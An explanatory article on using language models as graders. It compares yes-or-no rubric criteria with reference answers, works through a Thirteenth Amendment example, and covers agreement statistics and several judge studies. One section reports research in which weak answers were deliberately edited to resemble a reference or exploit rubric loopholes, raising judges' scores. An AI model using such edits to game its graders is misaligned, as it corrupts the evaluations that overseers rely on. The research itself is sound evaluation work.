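# Judging answers by separate yes-or-no criteria or by comparison with a reference answer

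## Two ways to ask a language model to grade an answer

LLM-as-a-judge means using a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to grade text. The grading model is called the judge, and the text it grades, which usually comes from another model, is called the candidate answer. Researchers and companies use judges to score models on benchmarks and to produce the rewards used to train models.

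A language model acting as a judge commonly grades an answer in one of two ways. It may receive a reference answer, a text supplied as the standard of correctness, and return one verdict on the whole candidate answer. Or it may receive a rubric, a list of criteria that each state one requirement, and return a yes or a no on each. Researchers use the term decomposition for replacing one overall judgement with several narrower ones. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics in work on language models, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) say that decomposition makes grading more reliable and easier to interpret. A popular explanation is that narrow questions make the judge's task easier.

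A short program can mark a multiple-choice exam by matching letters, but proofs, essays and translations need a reader. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) describes that reader as historically the costly part of turning an exam into a benchmark. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE need no reader because they count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference. They work badly on free text, because an answer with one wrong year can share nearly every word with the correct answer while a good paraphrase shares few. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) adds that these measures miss fluency, coherence and creativity, and that human annotation is too slow and expensive to run at scale.

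Li and colleagues treat the judge as a function that takes the type of evaluation (one answer alone, two side by side, or a whole list to rank), the criteria, the item to grade and, optionally, reference material. It returns a result, an explanation and feedback on how to improve the answer. Criteria and references are separate inputs, so a judge can receive both.

### One answer graded twice

One example is a question with a short factual answer, adapted from *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026), which took the original from ASQA, a collection of ambiguous questions.

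- Question: When did Congress pass the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, and when did the states ratify it?
- Reference answer: The Senate passed it on 8 April 1864 and the House of Representatives on 31 January 1865. Ratification was complete on 6 December 1865.
- Candidate answer: The House passed it on 31 January 1865, and ratification was complete on 6 December 1865, by which time all 36 states had ratified it.

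The reference is accurate. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center gives the same dates for the two votes, and the National Archives' *13th Amendment to the U.S. Constitution* gives the same date for ratification. The candidate has two of the three dates right, leaves out the Senate and ends with a false statement. Ratification required three quarters of the states, and according to the National Archives Foundation's *13th Amendment*, that number was reached in December 1865 when Georgia became the 27th state to ratify.

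For a free comparison with the reference, a minimal prompt would be:

> Compare the candidate answer with the reference answer. Label it "supported", "partially supported" or "unsupported", and give a one-sentence reason.

The three labels are Zhang's. A careful judge might return:

> The reference partially supports the candidate answer. The candidate gives the House vote and the ratification date but omits the Senate vote, and the reference does not support the claim about all 36 states.

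Only the label counts toward the score. A judge would return the same label if it detected only the omission or only the falsehood. A numerical scale has a different problem. The baseline judge in *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital work, is told little more than "You are a holistic judge" and asked for one overall score from 1 to 5. With a prompt like that, either a 3 or a 4 would be defensible for the candidate above, because the prompt doesn't specify how many points to deduct for a missing vote or whether to deduct more for a false addition.

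To grade the same answer by criteria, the prompt would instead be:

> For each criterion, answer yes if the candidate answer meets it and no if it does not. Give a short reason.

| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| States that the Senate passed the amendment on 8 April 1864 | No | The answer does not mention the Senate |
| States that the House passed the amendment on 31 January 1865 | Yes | Same date |
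| States that ratification was complete on 6 December 1865 | Yes | Same date |

The candidate meets two of the three criteria, so it scores 0.67. The false claim about 36 states does not lower this score because no criterion covers it.

The wording of these criteria follows common advice. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends that each criterion test one thing and contain everything the judge needs to check it. "Mentions the capital city of Canada" fails the second requirement because the judge must recall that the capital is Ottawa. A criterion that follows this advice therefore contains part of the reference answer, so the judge in the second grading has all three dates even though it never sees the reference itself.

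### Five choices inside the contrast

The two grading methods differ in at least five ways, and a designer can decide each one independently. An experiment that compares the two methods as wholes can show which did better on some set of answers, but not which of these differences caused the result.

One choice is whether to give the judge a reference answer, criteria, both or neither. Many systems use both. *AsymmetryZero* (2026), a framework for turning experts' preferences into tests, grades each criterion separately, some by exact match with a reference text and others by a vote of several judges. Lin counts the official answer as part of the rubric, so "with a rubric" in that paper often means that the judge also has a reference.

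Criteria also often come from a reference answer. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of expert-level tasks, a language model drafts the criteria from the task and an expert's answer, and experts then rewrite them. Incidental details of the reference can become requirements this way. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), which describes a system for grading students' programming notebooks, reports that criteria drafted from the instructor's solution tend to require exactly what the instructor did, such as removing the number of bedrooms from a data set when a student could reasonably have removed something else. The system makes a second model call to loosen such criteria, and course staff then edit them before grading starts.

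A designer must also decide whether to split the reference or the candidate. The three criteria above come from reference-side decomposition, which divides the reference into facts and checks whether the candidate covers each one. Candidate-side decomposition, used in the factuality measure FActScore, divides the candidate into claims and checks each one against the reference. For the Thirteenth Amendment answer, this gives a yes for the House vote, a yes for the ratification date and a no for the 36 states. The score is again two out of three, but this time the answer loses a point for the false addition, not for the missing Senate vote.

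A judge can assess the criteria together or separately. In a joint call, one request contains all the criteria and the judge returns a verdict on each. The legal grading prompt in *JudgmentBench* (2026) uses a joint call, in which the judge must fill in a single structured record with an entry for every rubric item, even when the answer is a refusal. With separate calls, each request contains one criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) make separate calls the default in *Autorubric*, a software framework for rubric grading, so three judges and ten criteria require thirty requests. They do this because of the halo effect, the tendency of a general impression, or of one verdict, to pull the other verdicts towards it. For example, a judge that has just failed the candidate on the Senate vote might grade the next date more harshly.

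Verdicts can be binary or graded. A graded version of the Senate criterion might give half a point for "the Senate passed it in 1864". Autorubric can mix yes-or-no criteria, ordered levels and unordered categories in one rubric, and it lets the judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion. Chen and colleagues call criteria atomic when they are so small that the judge only has to decide whether an answer meets them, not how fully.

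Last, something has to turn the verdicts into a score. This step is aggregation, and either a formula or the judge can do it. AsymmetryZero uses a weighted sum,

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \hat{v}_i,$$

where $\hat{v}_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_i$ is the weight of that criterion. The answer passes if $S$ reaches a set threshold. With equal weights adding up to 1, the Thirteenth Amendment answer scores 0.67. If ratification counts double, it scores 0.75, and a threshold of 0.7 would fail it in the first case and pass it in the second on identical verdicts. HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, sums the points for the criteria an answer meets and divides by the maximum available, as *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) explains. InFoBench, a test of instruction following, takes the plain share of yeses.

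The alternative is to let the judge combine its judgements on the items. In *CARE-RL* (2026), a training method, the grading model writes a judgement on each item and then produces the final score, with no fixed rule connecting the two. Zhang's judges also give the overall verdict themselves. Their output format puts the verdict before the lists of claims, so a judge that follows that order writes its conclusion before the items meant to support it.

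Zhang's reference-side judge is a good illustration of how freely the choices recombine:

| Choice | Free comparison | Three criteria | Zhang's reference-side judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard supplied | Reference answer | Criteria | Reference answer |
| What is split | Nothing | The reference, in advance | The reference, by the judge |
| Calls | One | One joint call, or three separate | One |
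| Verdicts | Three labels | Yes or no | Covered or missing for each claim, then three labels |
| Who combines | The judge | A formula | The judge |

### Reliability, validity and measures of agreement

A claim that one design "works better" can mean that its scores are more reliable or that they are more valid. Scores are reliable if they stay the same across repeated runs or different judges, and valid if they measure what they are meant to measure. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of guidelines for using judges, follows measurement theory in calling a measurement valid when its scores can reasonably be read as statements about the concept being assessed. A judge that wrongly labels the Thirteenth Amendment answer "supported" on every run is reliable across runs, but its label is not valid.

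*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges in four domains by making small edits to the text under review. Some edits preserved the meaning at issue and should not have affected the verdict, while others changed that meaning and should have changed the verdict. The judges scored 0.945 for holding steady under the first kind of edit but only 0.319 for responding to the second. Papers also differ in how they use the term "reliability". *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) lists validity as one component of reliability, so an overall "reliability" score may include agreement with human labels.

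Most experiments on judges compare the judge's verdicts with someone else's. Agreement with expert graders is evidence of validity, at least where the experts are sound, but agreement among judges is evidence only of reliability. Researchers use the same statistics to measure both kinds of agreement.

Suppose human graders marked ten answers on one criterion, eight yes and two no. Judge A marks all ten yes. Judge B agrees with the human graders on seven of the eight yeses and one of the two noes.

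| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Macro F1 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.00 | 0.38 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the human ones. It makes the two judges look equal, although Judge A says yes every time and could do so without reading the answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on the true yeses and its accuracy on the true noes. Judge A gets 100% on the yeses and 0% on the noes, so its balanced accuracy is 0.50.

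Macro F1 also gives both verdicts equal weight, because it is the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no". The F1 for "yes" is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's yeses that are right) and recall (the share of the true yeses that the judge finds). The F1 for "no" is calculated the same way. For Judge A, macro F1 is the average of 0.89 and 0.

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, given how often each party says yes, then

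$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Judge A marks every answer "yes" and the humans mark 80% of them "yes", so they would agree on 80% of answers by chance. Their observed agreement is also 80%, so Judge A's kappa is 0. Chance agreement for Judge B is 68%, so its kappa is $0.12/0.32$, or about 0.38. For scores on ordered levels, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones.

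Kendall's tau measures how closely two graders' rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of answers that both graders put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four answers make six pairs, so a judge that reverses one pair scores $(5-1)/6$, or 0.67. One version adjusts for ties, which matter a great deal when scores are counts of yeses. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, chose tau because models and people use the same scale differently, with models often bunching or shifting their scores.

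That tolerance of shifts can hide grading errors. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, makes the general point that correlation can be perfect even when every grade is three points too high. Such an error doesn't change how the answers rank, but it can lift a failing answer above the pass mark.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) can register the error. In the form that Lin uses, it is the share of variance in scores that reflects differences between answers and not differences between judges. As a formula,

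$$\text{ICC} = \frac{V_a}{V_a + V_j + V_e},$$

where $V_a$ is the variance between answers, $V_j$ the variance between judges and $V_e$ whatever is left over. If one judge gives three answers 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 4, 5 and 6, tau is a perfect 1. The three variances are 1, 4.5 and 0, so this ICC is $1/5.5$, or only 0.18.

The ICC can be low even when judges disagree little, because it also depends on how much marks vary between answers. In one group of Lin's exam questions the ICC was 0.466, against 0.953 in another, yet the typical gap between the highest and lowest judge was slightly smaller in the first group (0.080 of full marks, against 0.092). The judges gave all the answers in the first group nearly the same mark, so ordinary noise made up a larger part of the variance.

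### Analytic and holistic rubrics in education

Teachers debated whether to grade work as a whole or by its parts long before language models existed. In education, a holistic rubric produces a single judgement of a piece of work, while an analytic rubric produces a separate score for each criterion. A holistic rubric can still be detailed. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026), a paper on essay scoring, quotes one that lists the features that count as evidence for each score from 1 to 4. The judge picks the description that fits best overall, so an essay can earn a score without showing every feature listed for it. A yes-or-no checklist lacks this flexibility unless the scoring formula provides it.

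The closest human counterpart to the two gradings of the Thirteenth Amendment answer is probably *Assessment of writing ability in secondary education* (Schipolowski and Böhme, 2016), a study of German schoolchildren's writing. In the study, 1,365 eighth graders wrote short persuasive and informative texts. Seven markers judged the texts on 14 yes-or-no criteria, including punctuation, text structure and whether the main information was there. Another seven gave each text a single score for overall quality on a five-level scale.

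Two markers reached a kappa of 0.46 on a typical criterion, while the overall scale had a median ICC of 0.69. Kappa and the ICC are comparable in size for yes-or-no verdicts, so the individual criteria were clearly less reliable than the overall impression. "Vocabulary" did so badly that the researchers dropped it from later analyses. But the sum of all 14 criteria had a median ICC of 0.73, about the same as the overall scale, presumably because some disagreements on single criteria cancelled out. Both systems also measured the same underlying ability.

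This study does not isolate the effect of decomposition either. The markers with the checklist judged all 14 criteria on one text before moving to the next, much as a model does when it judges every criterion in a single call, so a halo effect could easily have influenced their answers. Each marker also had around 80 hours of training, whereas a language-model judge often has only a prompt.

Other studies of human markers give little reason to expect one method to outperform the other. Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick (2026), in *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework*, had assessors give every undergraduate essay both a holistic and an analytic score, and found no significant difference between the two. Experienced assessors came closer to the final grade than inexperienced ones. Ellison (2026), in *A systematic review of rubric types*,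 reviewed 63 studies from higher education and could not say which design works best, partly because many of the studies describe their rubrics in too little detail to classify them. Ellison also finds the labels "analytic" and "holistic" too coarse for the variety of rubrics in use.

Research on language models uses the labels even more loosely. Zhang's "holistic" judge returns one overall verdict, which matches the usage in education. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, apply "holistic" to a judge that reads the whole rubric at once but still returns one verdict per criterion. A teacher would call that analytic scoring, and the paper is comparing one joint call with separate calls. Their Autorubric paper uses "holistic" for a single overall score. A finding that "holistic" judging did as well as judging by criterion may therefore have nothing to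 do with decomposition. The quickest way to check is to count how many verdicts the judge returned for each answer.

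## What a reference answer gives the judge, and how it misleads

A judge that has a reference answer does not need to solve the question. To grade the Thirteenth Amendment answer unaided, it would have to recall when each chamber of Congress voted and when ratification was complete. With the reference in the prompt, it only has to check whether the dates in two short texts match. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), an early study of judges on free-form questions, found that a model with the reference could accurately grade answers to questions it had got wrong itself.

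Li and colleagues note in their survey that judges do badly without references where they lack the relevant knowledge, but that the quality and variety of the references limit how well judges can do with them.

### Lin's examination study

Lin measured how much the reference helps, using 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national examinations that covered eight subjects, from mathematics to Chinese. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered the questions at low, medium and high reasoning effort. This gave six sets of answers, to which Lin added a set of the official answers, where the examining board publishes them, and a set of blank answers. The same six combinations of model and effort then served as judges. Each graded all eight sets three times, which produced 3,456 verdicts in total. For each verdict, the judge assigned every criterion one of its defined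 levels.

The choice of judge hardly affected the scores. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between judges only 0.2%. More reasoning effort by the writer raised its score by up to 0.143 of full marks, while more by the judge changed scores by at most 0.006. Stronger and more expensive models gave nearly the same scores when Lin tried them as judges.

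To find out why, Lin ran two ablations, experiments that remove part of a system to see what depends on it, on twelve of the questions, with the same answers and the same six judges. In one, the judges still had the official answer but not the criteria or their levels. In the other, they had only the question and the candidate answer.

| Standard given to the judge | ICC | Rise in scores (share of full marks) | Spread between writers |
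|---|---|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 | Baseline | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | 0.016 | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | 0.074 | 68% |

The last column compares the spread of the judges' scores for the six writers with the spread under the full rubric. Each figure is the median across the five questions on which the writers' scores differed appreciably. Removing the criteria did not narrow the spread, but removing the official answer as well narrowed it by about a third.

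The questions behind that median varied widely. Without the official answer, a mathematics question kept 108% of its spread and a civics question kept 102%. Lin's explanation is that a judge can work out these two answers for itself. Questions that a judge can only check against the official answer kept between 30% and 36% of their spread. Reasoning effort also began to matter without it. GPT-5.6 Luna's scores differed from the panel's full-rubric scores by an average of 0.143 of full marks at low effort and 0.114 at high effort. A judge without the official answer has to answer the question before it can grade a response, which gives a more capable judge an advantage.

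### Official answers that already contain the criteria

Lin concludes that the official answer provides nearly all the benefit and that the criteria are redundant once the judge has it. The study can't show that references are better than criteria, because Lin never gave the judges the criteria without the official answer.

Criteria alone might have worked just as well, because Taiwanese official answers and criteria overlap heavily. One example is the marking guide for the 2023 civics paper, *112 學年度分科測驗公民與社會考科非選擇題評分原則* (2023), from the year before the earliest papers in Lin's study. Its full-mark answer to a question on deliberative democracy consists of two phrases, one about equal communication and one about valuing consensus. Criteria A and B give three points each for the same two phrases. A judge with the official answer but not these criteria would lose almost no information about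 what a correct answer contains.

It would lose the rules for partial credit. The guide gives five points out of six if one phrase is exact and the other loose, and four if both are loose. When Lin removed the criteria, the average gap between the judges' highest and lowest scores for an answer grew by about a fifth, from 0.122 to 0.145 of full marks. The loss of such rules may explain this increase, which did not show up in the ICC.

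The ablations are also a weak test of decomposition. Six of the twelve questions had only one criterion, with several levels, so there was nothing to split. Lin lists three questions as essays with no official answer, so both ablations left the judge with the same material for those. Two questions were in both groups, which leaves five that had both an official answer and more than one criterion.

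No human marker graded any of the answers, so the ICC figures measure reliability, not validity. Lin provides a partial check at the two ends of the scale. With the full rubric, the empty set scored zero every time and the official answers averaged 0.990. But these results are weak evidence that the judges score a half-right answer correctly. This is a particular concern for the essays, where the judges' scores for the six writers differed by at most 0.04 of full marks, whichever standard the judges had. Either the models write equally good essays or the judges cannot tell the essays apart, and Lin's results don't show which.

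Examination boards also write unusually good references. According to the 2023 guide, markers look at candidates' responses before they settle the reference answer and the scoring standard. For the writing section of another national examination, the board based its rubric on a sample of 3,000 papers (Taipei Times, 2019). Many benchmarks instead use a reference that one expert or one model wrote in advance, and Lin's results probably overstate how much such a reference would help.

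### Judges that reward resemblance

A reference can also distort grading, even when everything in it is correct. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Curse of Knowledge* by editing weak answers to look more like the reference without improving them.

Their broader experiment used 1,056 pairs of answers from 12 kinds of task, with one answer in each pair known to be better. A language model edited the worse answer to borrow some of the reference's terms, structure and transitions, with instructions not to change its facts or reasoning. In a separate version, the edits targeted the rubric, for example by adding trivial facts and filler that sounded thorough. Six judges then scored the answers with and without the reference or rubric.

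The reference improved every judge's accuracy on the original pairs, by 0.57 to 4.74 percentage points, but reduced it on the edited pairs, by 0.19 to 4.50 points. Rubrics showed a similar but weaker pattern, improving accuracy for five of the six judges on the original pairs, by up to 3.28 points, and reducing it for all six on the edited pairs, by up to 2.21 points.

Most of the drop in accuracy came from the edits, not the reference. Without a reference, the judge DeepSeek-V3 was right on 69.24% of the original pairs and 59.72% of the edited ones. Showing it the reference lowered its accuracy by only another 1.66 points. Some of the edits may also have made the weaker answers slightly better, so scoring them higher may not have been entirely a mistake.

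A second experiment used 400 harder items and targeted five biases separately. Three come from reference material:

- Format bias is a preference for answers that share the reference's style.
- Solution fixation is a preference for answers that share its method or plot.
- Stereotype amplification is a preference for clichéd behaviour that the reference or background material brings to mind.

The other two come from rubrics. Criteria loophole bias means the judge overlooks faults that no criterion mentions, and criteria entanglement is a halo effect between criteria.

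For mathematics, an edit succeeded if the judge had found the error in a flawed solution and then failed to find it in the edited version. For role play and creative writing, it succeeded if the score rose by a set amount. The success rates for the judge DeepSeek-R1 were as follows:

| Bias targeted | Olympiad mathematics | Role play | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited answers) | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
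| Format | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Solution fixation | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Stereotype amplification | Not tested | 0.20 | Not tested |
| Criteria loophole | Not tested | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Criteria entanglement | Not tested | 0.21 | 0.34 |

Solution fixation had the largest effect in all three domains. The mathematics result is the most convincing. The editing model had to keep every error in its original step while rewriting the solution to use the reference's theorems and methods, so a judge that loses track of the error is clearly judging less accurately.

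The results for writing are harder to interpret. In one story, the edits added events from the reference's plot, so that an anonymous traveller became a troubled woman carrying a blank journal. The story's score from another judge, QwQ-32B, rose from 5.19 to 6.81. Li, Wang and colleagues argue that the changes spoiled the story's subtlety, but they give no human scores for the edited versions, and some readers might well prefer them. In role play, one criterion is whether characters react as they do in the reference dialogue, so a judge that rewards resemblance is partly following instructions.

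The role-play rubric also shows that design can limit the biases that rubrics cause. It deducts points for specific flaws and scores each dimension independently, which the researchers credit for the weaker entanglement there. They gave judges dialogues with up to 20 known flaws. A judge that assessed all dimensions together never reported more than about 15. Scoring one dimension at a time removed this limit, but the judges then reported one or two flaws even in dialogues that had none.

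### Judges that overrule the reference

Judges can also give the reference too little weight. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and checked whether judges still graded by them. The questions came from four collections. A random swap used another answer from the same collection, usually an absurd one, and a plausible swap used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. Each question had one candidate answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. The judge had to mark a candidate correct if it agreed with whichever reference was in the prompt.

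Many of the 13 judges failed at this. With random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Most of its mistakes were rejections of candidates that matched the wrong reference. It accepted only 14% of these, while it rejected 85.5% of the candidates that gave the correct answer. When the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book* and the reference answer was Bing Russell, a judge reasoned that the reference was wrong and failed a candidate that gave the same answer.

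The judge's own knowledge seems to cause the gap in accuracy. The gap was larger for facts that rarely change, which models probably know well, and smaller for facts that change quickly. It nearly disappeared when the researchers replaced the reference with the judge's own wrong answer to the question. On those questions the original reference contradicted the judge's answer, yet the judge graded about as accurately with it as with a reference that matched its answer. This is mildly reassuring, because judges may accept a reference that corrects them more readily than an absurd one.

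Changing the prompt helped only somewhat. Explicitly telling GPT-4o to rely on the reference alone reduced its loss on the SciQ random swaps from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason before giving a verdict increased that loss to 66.2 but reduced the loss on plausible swaps.

Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models are no better at this, which is true of several model families they tested. But GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any collection, so the problem is much smaller in at least one more recent model. Not all reasoning models do this well, as Qwen-3-4B-think, a small one, lost 40 points on the SciQ random swaps. Its mistakes were mostly the reverse of GPT-4o's, as it often accepted the true answer when the reference contradicted that answer.

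Whether a judge is at fault for overruling a wrong reference depends on what the score is meant to measure. It is at fault if the score is meant to measure agreement with the reference, but GPT-4o was right to reject Bing Russell if the score is meant to measure truth. A designer who doesn't know whether a judge will follow a wrong reference or overrule it can't interpret its scores.

The two studies also point to different conclusions about reasoning models. In *Curse of Knowledge*, resemblance to the reference swayed reasoning models more than ordinary ones. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B followed swapped references much better than the ordinary version. A judge that gives the reference more weight might do both. If so, training judges to follow references more closely could worsen solution fixation.

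### A correct answer by a different route

Suppose the task is to prove that $n^2 + n$ is even for every positive whole number $n$, and the reference answer uses induction. It checks $n = 1$ and then shows that if the claim holds for one number, it holds for the next. A candidate instead gives a shorter proof that is also correct. It factors $n^2 + n$ into $n(n+1)$, which is even because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

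*Curse of Knowledge* defines solution fixation to include penalizing valid answers that differ from the reference, but it tested only whether judges reward flawed answers that resemble the reference. So the experiment doesn't show how often a judge would mark down the shorter proof. Some penalty seems likely, because a judge that gives extra credit for a familiar method will tend to rank unfamiliar ones lower.

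Criteria copied from the reference would make the problem worse. The correct proof would get a no on both "checks the case $n = 1$" and "shows that the claim for $n$ implies the claim for $n + 1$", so it would score zero out of two. A judge making an overall judgement can recognise a valid alternative and allow for it, but a judge answering these two questions honestly cannot. The notebook-grading system in *Beyond Unit Tests* loosens such criteria before use for this reason.

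A criterion such as "proves the claim for every positive whole number without an invalid step" accepts both proofs, but it removes most of the help the reference provided, because the judge must now check the mathematics itself. That may be acceptable for a problem this easy, or for ones like Lin's mathematics question, which kept its spread without a key. On a problem the judge can't solve, a criterion that accepts any method may be fair in principle and still produce unreliable verdicts.

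### A question with many good answers

When a question has several good answers, a single reference shows only one of them. The marking guide for the 2022 civics paper, *111 學年度分科測驗公民與社會考科非選擇題評分原則*, deals with this by listing alternatives. One question asks candidates to name a legal principle (the confidentiality of criminal investigations) and give one reason it matters. The official answer lists three reasons joined by "or": the public may condemn a suspect before the court has ruled, the suspect may not get a fair trial, and damage to privacy and reputation may be irreversible.

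The criteria keep the "or", so full marks require the right principle and any one of the three reasons. A careless designer, or a model told to make every criterion test one thing, could easily turn the three reasons into three separate criteria. An answer with the right principle and one reason deserves full marks, but it would then meet only two of the four criteria and score 0.5. The scoring formula has to count one acceptable reason as enough.

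Even a well-made list of alternatives leaves out good answers that nobody thought of. A fourth valid reason would fail the listed criteria, and a judge that compares it strictly with the reference would also reject it. Examiners can reduce this problem by reading many responses before they finalize the standard, as the Taiwanese boards do.

Nobody can list every good answer to a story or essay prompt. In a role-play example in *Curse of Knowledge*, the judge marked down a response in which a character asks questions, because she is almost silent in the reference scene, though a livelier scene might have worked as well. Criteria could do better than a reference here if they describe qualities rather than content. For example, "the character's choices fit her situation" allows many more scenes than "the character stays silent until the end". But the judge must then assess quality, and the near-identical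 essay scores in Lin's study suggest that judges may not do this well.

### A reference that is wrong or silent

Suppose a typing error in the Thirteenth Amendment reference puts the House vote in 1864, and the candidate gives the correct year, 1865. Whether the candidate gets credit depends on the judge. On the SciQ random swaps, GPT-4o usually followed the wrong reference and marked a true answer incorrect, while Qwen-3-4B-think usually marked the true answer correct.

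Criteria drafted from this reference would contain the same error. One would require the answer to state that the House passed the amendment on 31 January 1864, and a judge that reads it literally would say no. The candidate's score would fall from two out of three to one out of three. Lee and colleagues tested references, not criteria, so we don't know how often a judge would overrule the criterion. A judge can answer "Does the answer state this date?" from the text alone, so this question might conflict less with the judge's knowledge than "Is this answer correct?" would. A list of criteria also makes each fact easy for a person to check before grading starts, but a reviewer who checks the list only against the faulty reference will miss the error.

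A reference that omits a detail causes a different problem. The Thirteenth Amendment reference doesn't say how many states had ratified, so comparing the candidate with it can only show that the claim about all 36 is unsupported. The comparison would give the same result if the candidate had correctly said 27. A judge will therefore mark down true details if it penalises every claim missing from the reference, and let false ones through if it ignores such claims.

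Criteria drawn from the reference omit the same points, so the false claim didn't lower the candidate's score in the three-criterion grading. Splitting the candidate into claims, as some of the designs Zhang compares do, at least draws attention to the unsupported claim but doesn't show whether it is false.

Under the 2023 civics guide, an answer that contains both required phrases but adds something wrong or contradictory gets five points instead of six. A designer could add a similar criterion, such as "contains no false statements", to the Thirteenth Amendment rubric. To apply it to the 36 states, the judge would have to rely on what it learned in training, and a judge that does so may also overrule the reference when the reference contradicts what it learned.

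## Splitting the candidate's claims or splitting the reference's

In the Thirteenth Amendment example, splitting the reference left the false claim about 36 states unchecked, while splitting the candidate did not reveal the missing Senate vote. In Zhang's experiments, which of the two the judge split mattered more than whether it split either one.

### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of the candidate's claims that the reference supports, and recall is the share of the reference's claims that the candidate covers. Both terms describe the content of an answer here, whereas in a judge's F1 score they describe the judge's verdicts.

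$$P = \frac{\text{candidate claims that the reference backs}}{\text{all candidate claims}} \qquad R = \frac{\text{reference claims that the candidate covers}}{\text{all reference claims}}$$

The Thirteenth Amendment answer got two out of three both ways, so its precision and recall are both 0.67. The two scores match only by coincidence, as small changes to the answer show:

| Candidate answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 |
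|---|---|---|---|---|
| House vote, ratification, "all 36 states" | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| House vote, ratification | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Ratification only | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| All three dates, "all 36 states" | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

F2 is a version of F1 that gives recall more weight. Both come from one formula, with $\beta$ set to 1 or 2:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

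Checking only the candidate's claims gives full marks to an answer that states just the ratification date, because the omitted Senate vote is never checked. Recall has the opposite weakness, since an answer with all three dates has perfect recall however many false claims it adds.

### FActScore

Claim-by-claim checking of language models became popular through FActScore, a measure that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, designed for long texts that mix truth and error. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences contained both supported and unsupported information. The researchers instead split each text into atomic facts, short statements that each convey one piece of information. They compare these to the "summarization content units" that Nenkova and Passonneau described in 2004. If $A_y$ is the set of atomic facts in a text $y$ and $C$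 is a trusted source, the score of the text is its precision:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

The researchers asked three systems for biographies of 183 people, and human annotators checked the facts against Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Human checking cost about four dollars per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version. Its results depended heavily on the source, much as Lin's judges depended on the official answer. When ChatGPT checked the facts in biographies by InstructGPT, an older model, without a source, it estimated a score of 82.1%, compared with 42.5% from the human annotators. With passages from Wikipedia in the prompt, its estimate fell to 47.6%.

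Wikipedia also covers much more than a short reference answer, so it supports many true details that the reference omits. Low precision against a short reference can therefore mean that an answer is wrong or just that it says more than the reference.

Min and colleagues state that FActScore measures precision and not recall. For example, a biography of Mary I of England can be accurate without explaining how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca and Vicuna both scored around 40%, even though Vicuna's biographies contained about 46 facts on average and Alpaca's about 17. The researchers recommend reporting the number of facts and the share of refusals with the score, although a count can't show whether the important facts are there.

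### Four judges with the same reference

Zhang compared four single-call designs for a judge that uses a reference to label an answer "supported", "partially supported" or "unsupported". The candidate-side judge splits the candidate into claims, the reference-side judge splits the reference, and the bidirectional judge splits both. The overall judge considers correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, and is instructed not to split the answer into claims.

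Zhang took 200 questions each from TruthfulQA (which targets common misconceptions), ASQA (ambiguous questions) and QAMPARI (questions with long lists of answers). Each question was paired with two candidate answers, which gave 400 rows per collection.

A mechanical procedure produced both the answers and their labels. The "supported" answer was always a word-for-word copy of the reference. The "partially supported" answer was the first half of the list of sub-questions and short answers for ASQA, and the first half of the answer list for QAMPARI. TruthfulQA had no partial answers, and its second candidate was a false answer labelled "unsupported".

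The table gives the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 as judge. The figures in brackets are the average number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per call.

| Design | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate-side | 0.9750 (336) | 0.7775 (570) | 0.9750 (803) |
| Overall | 0.9700 (365) | 0.8500 (493) | 0.9925 (511) |
| Reference-side | 0.9850 (327) | 0.9750 (631) | 0.9950 (862) |
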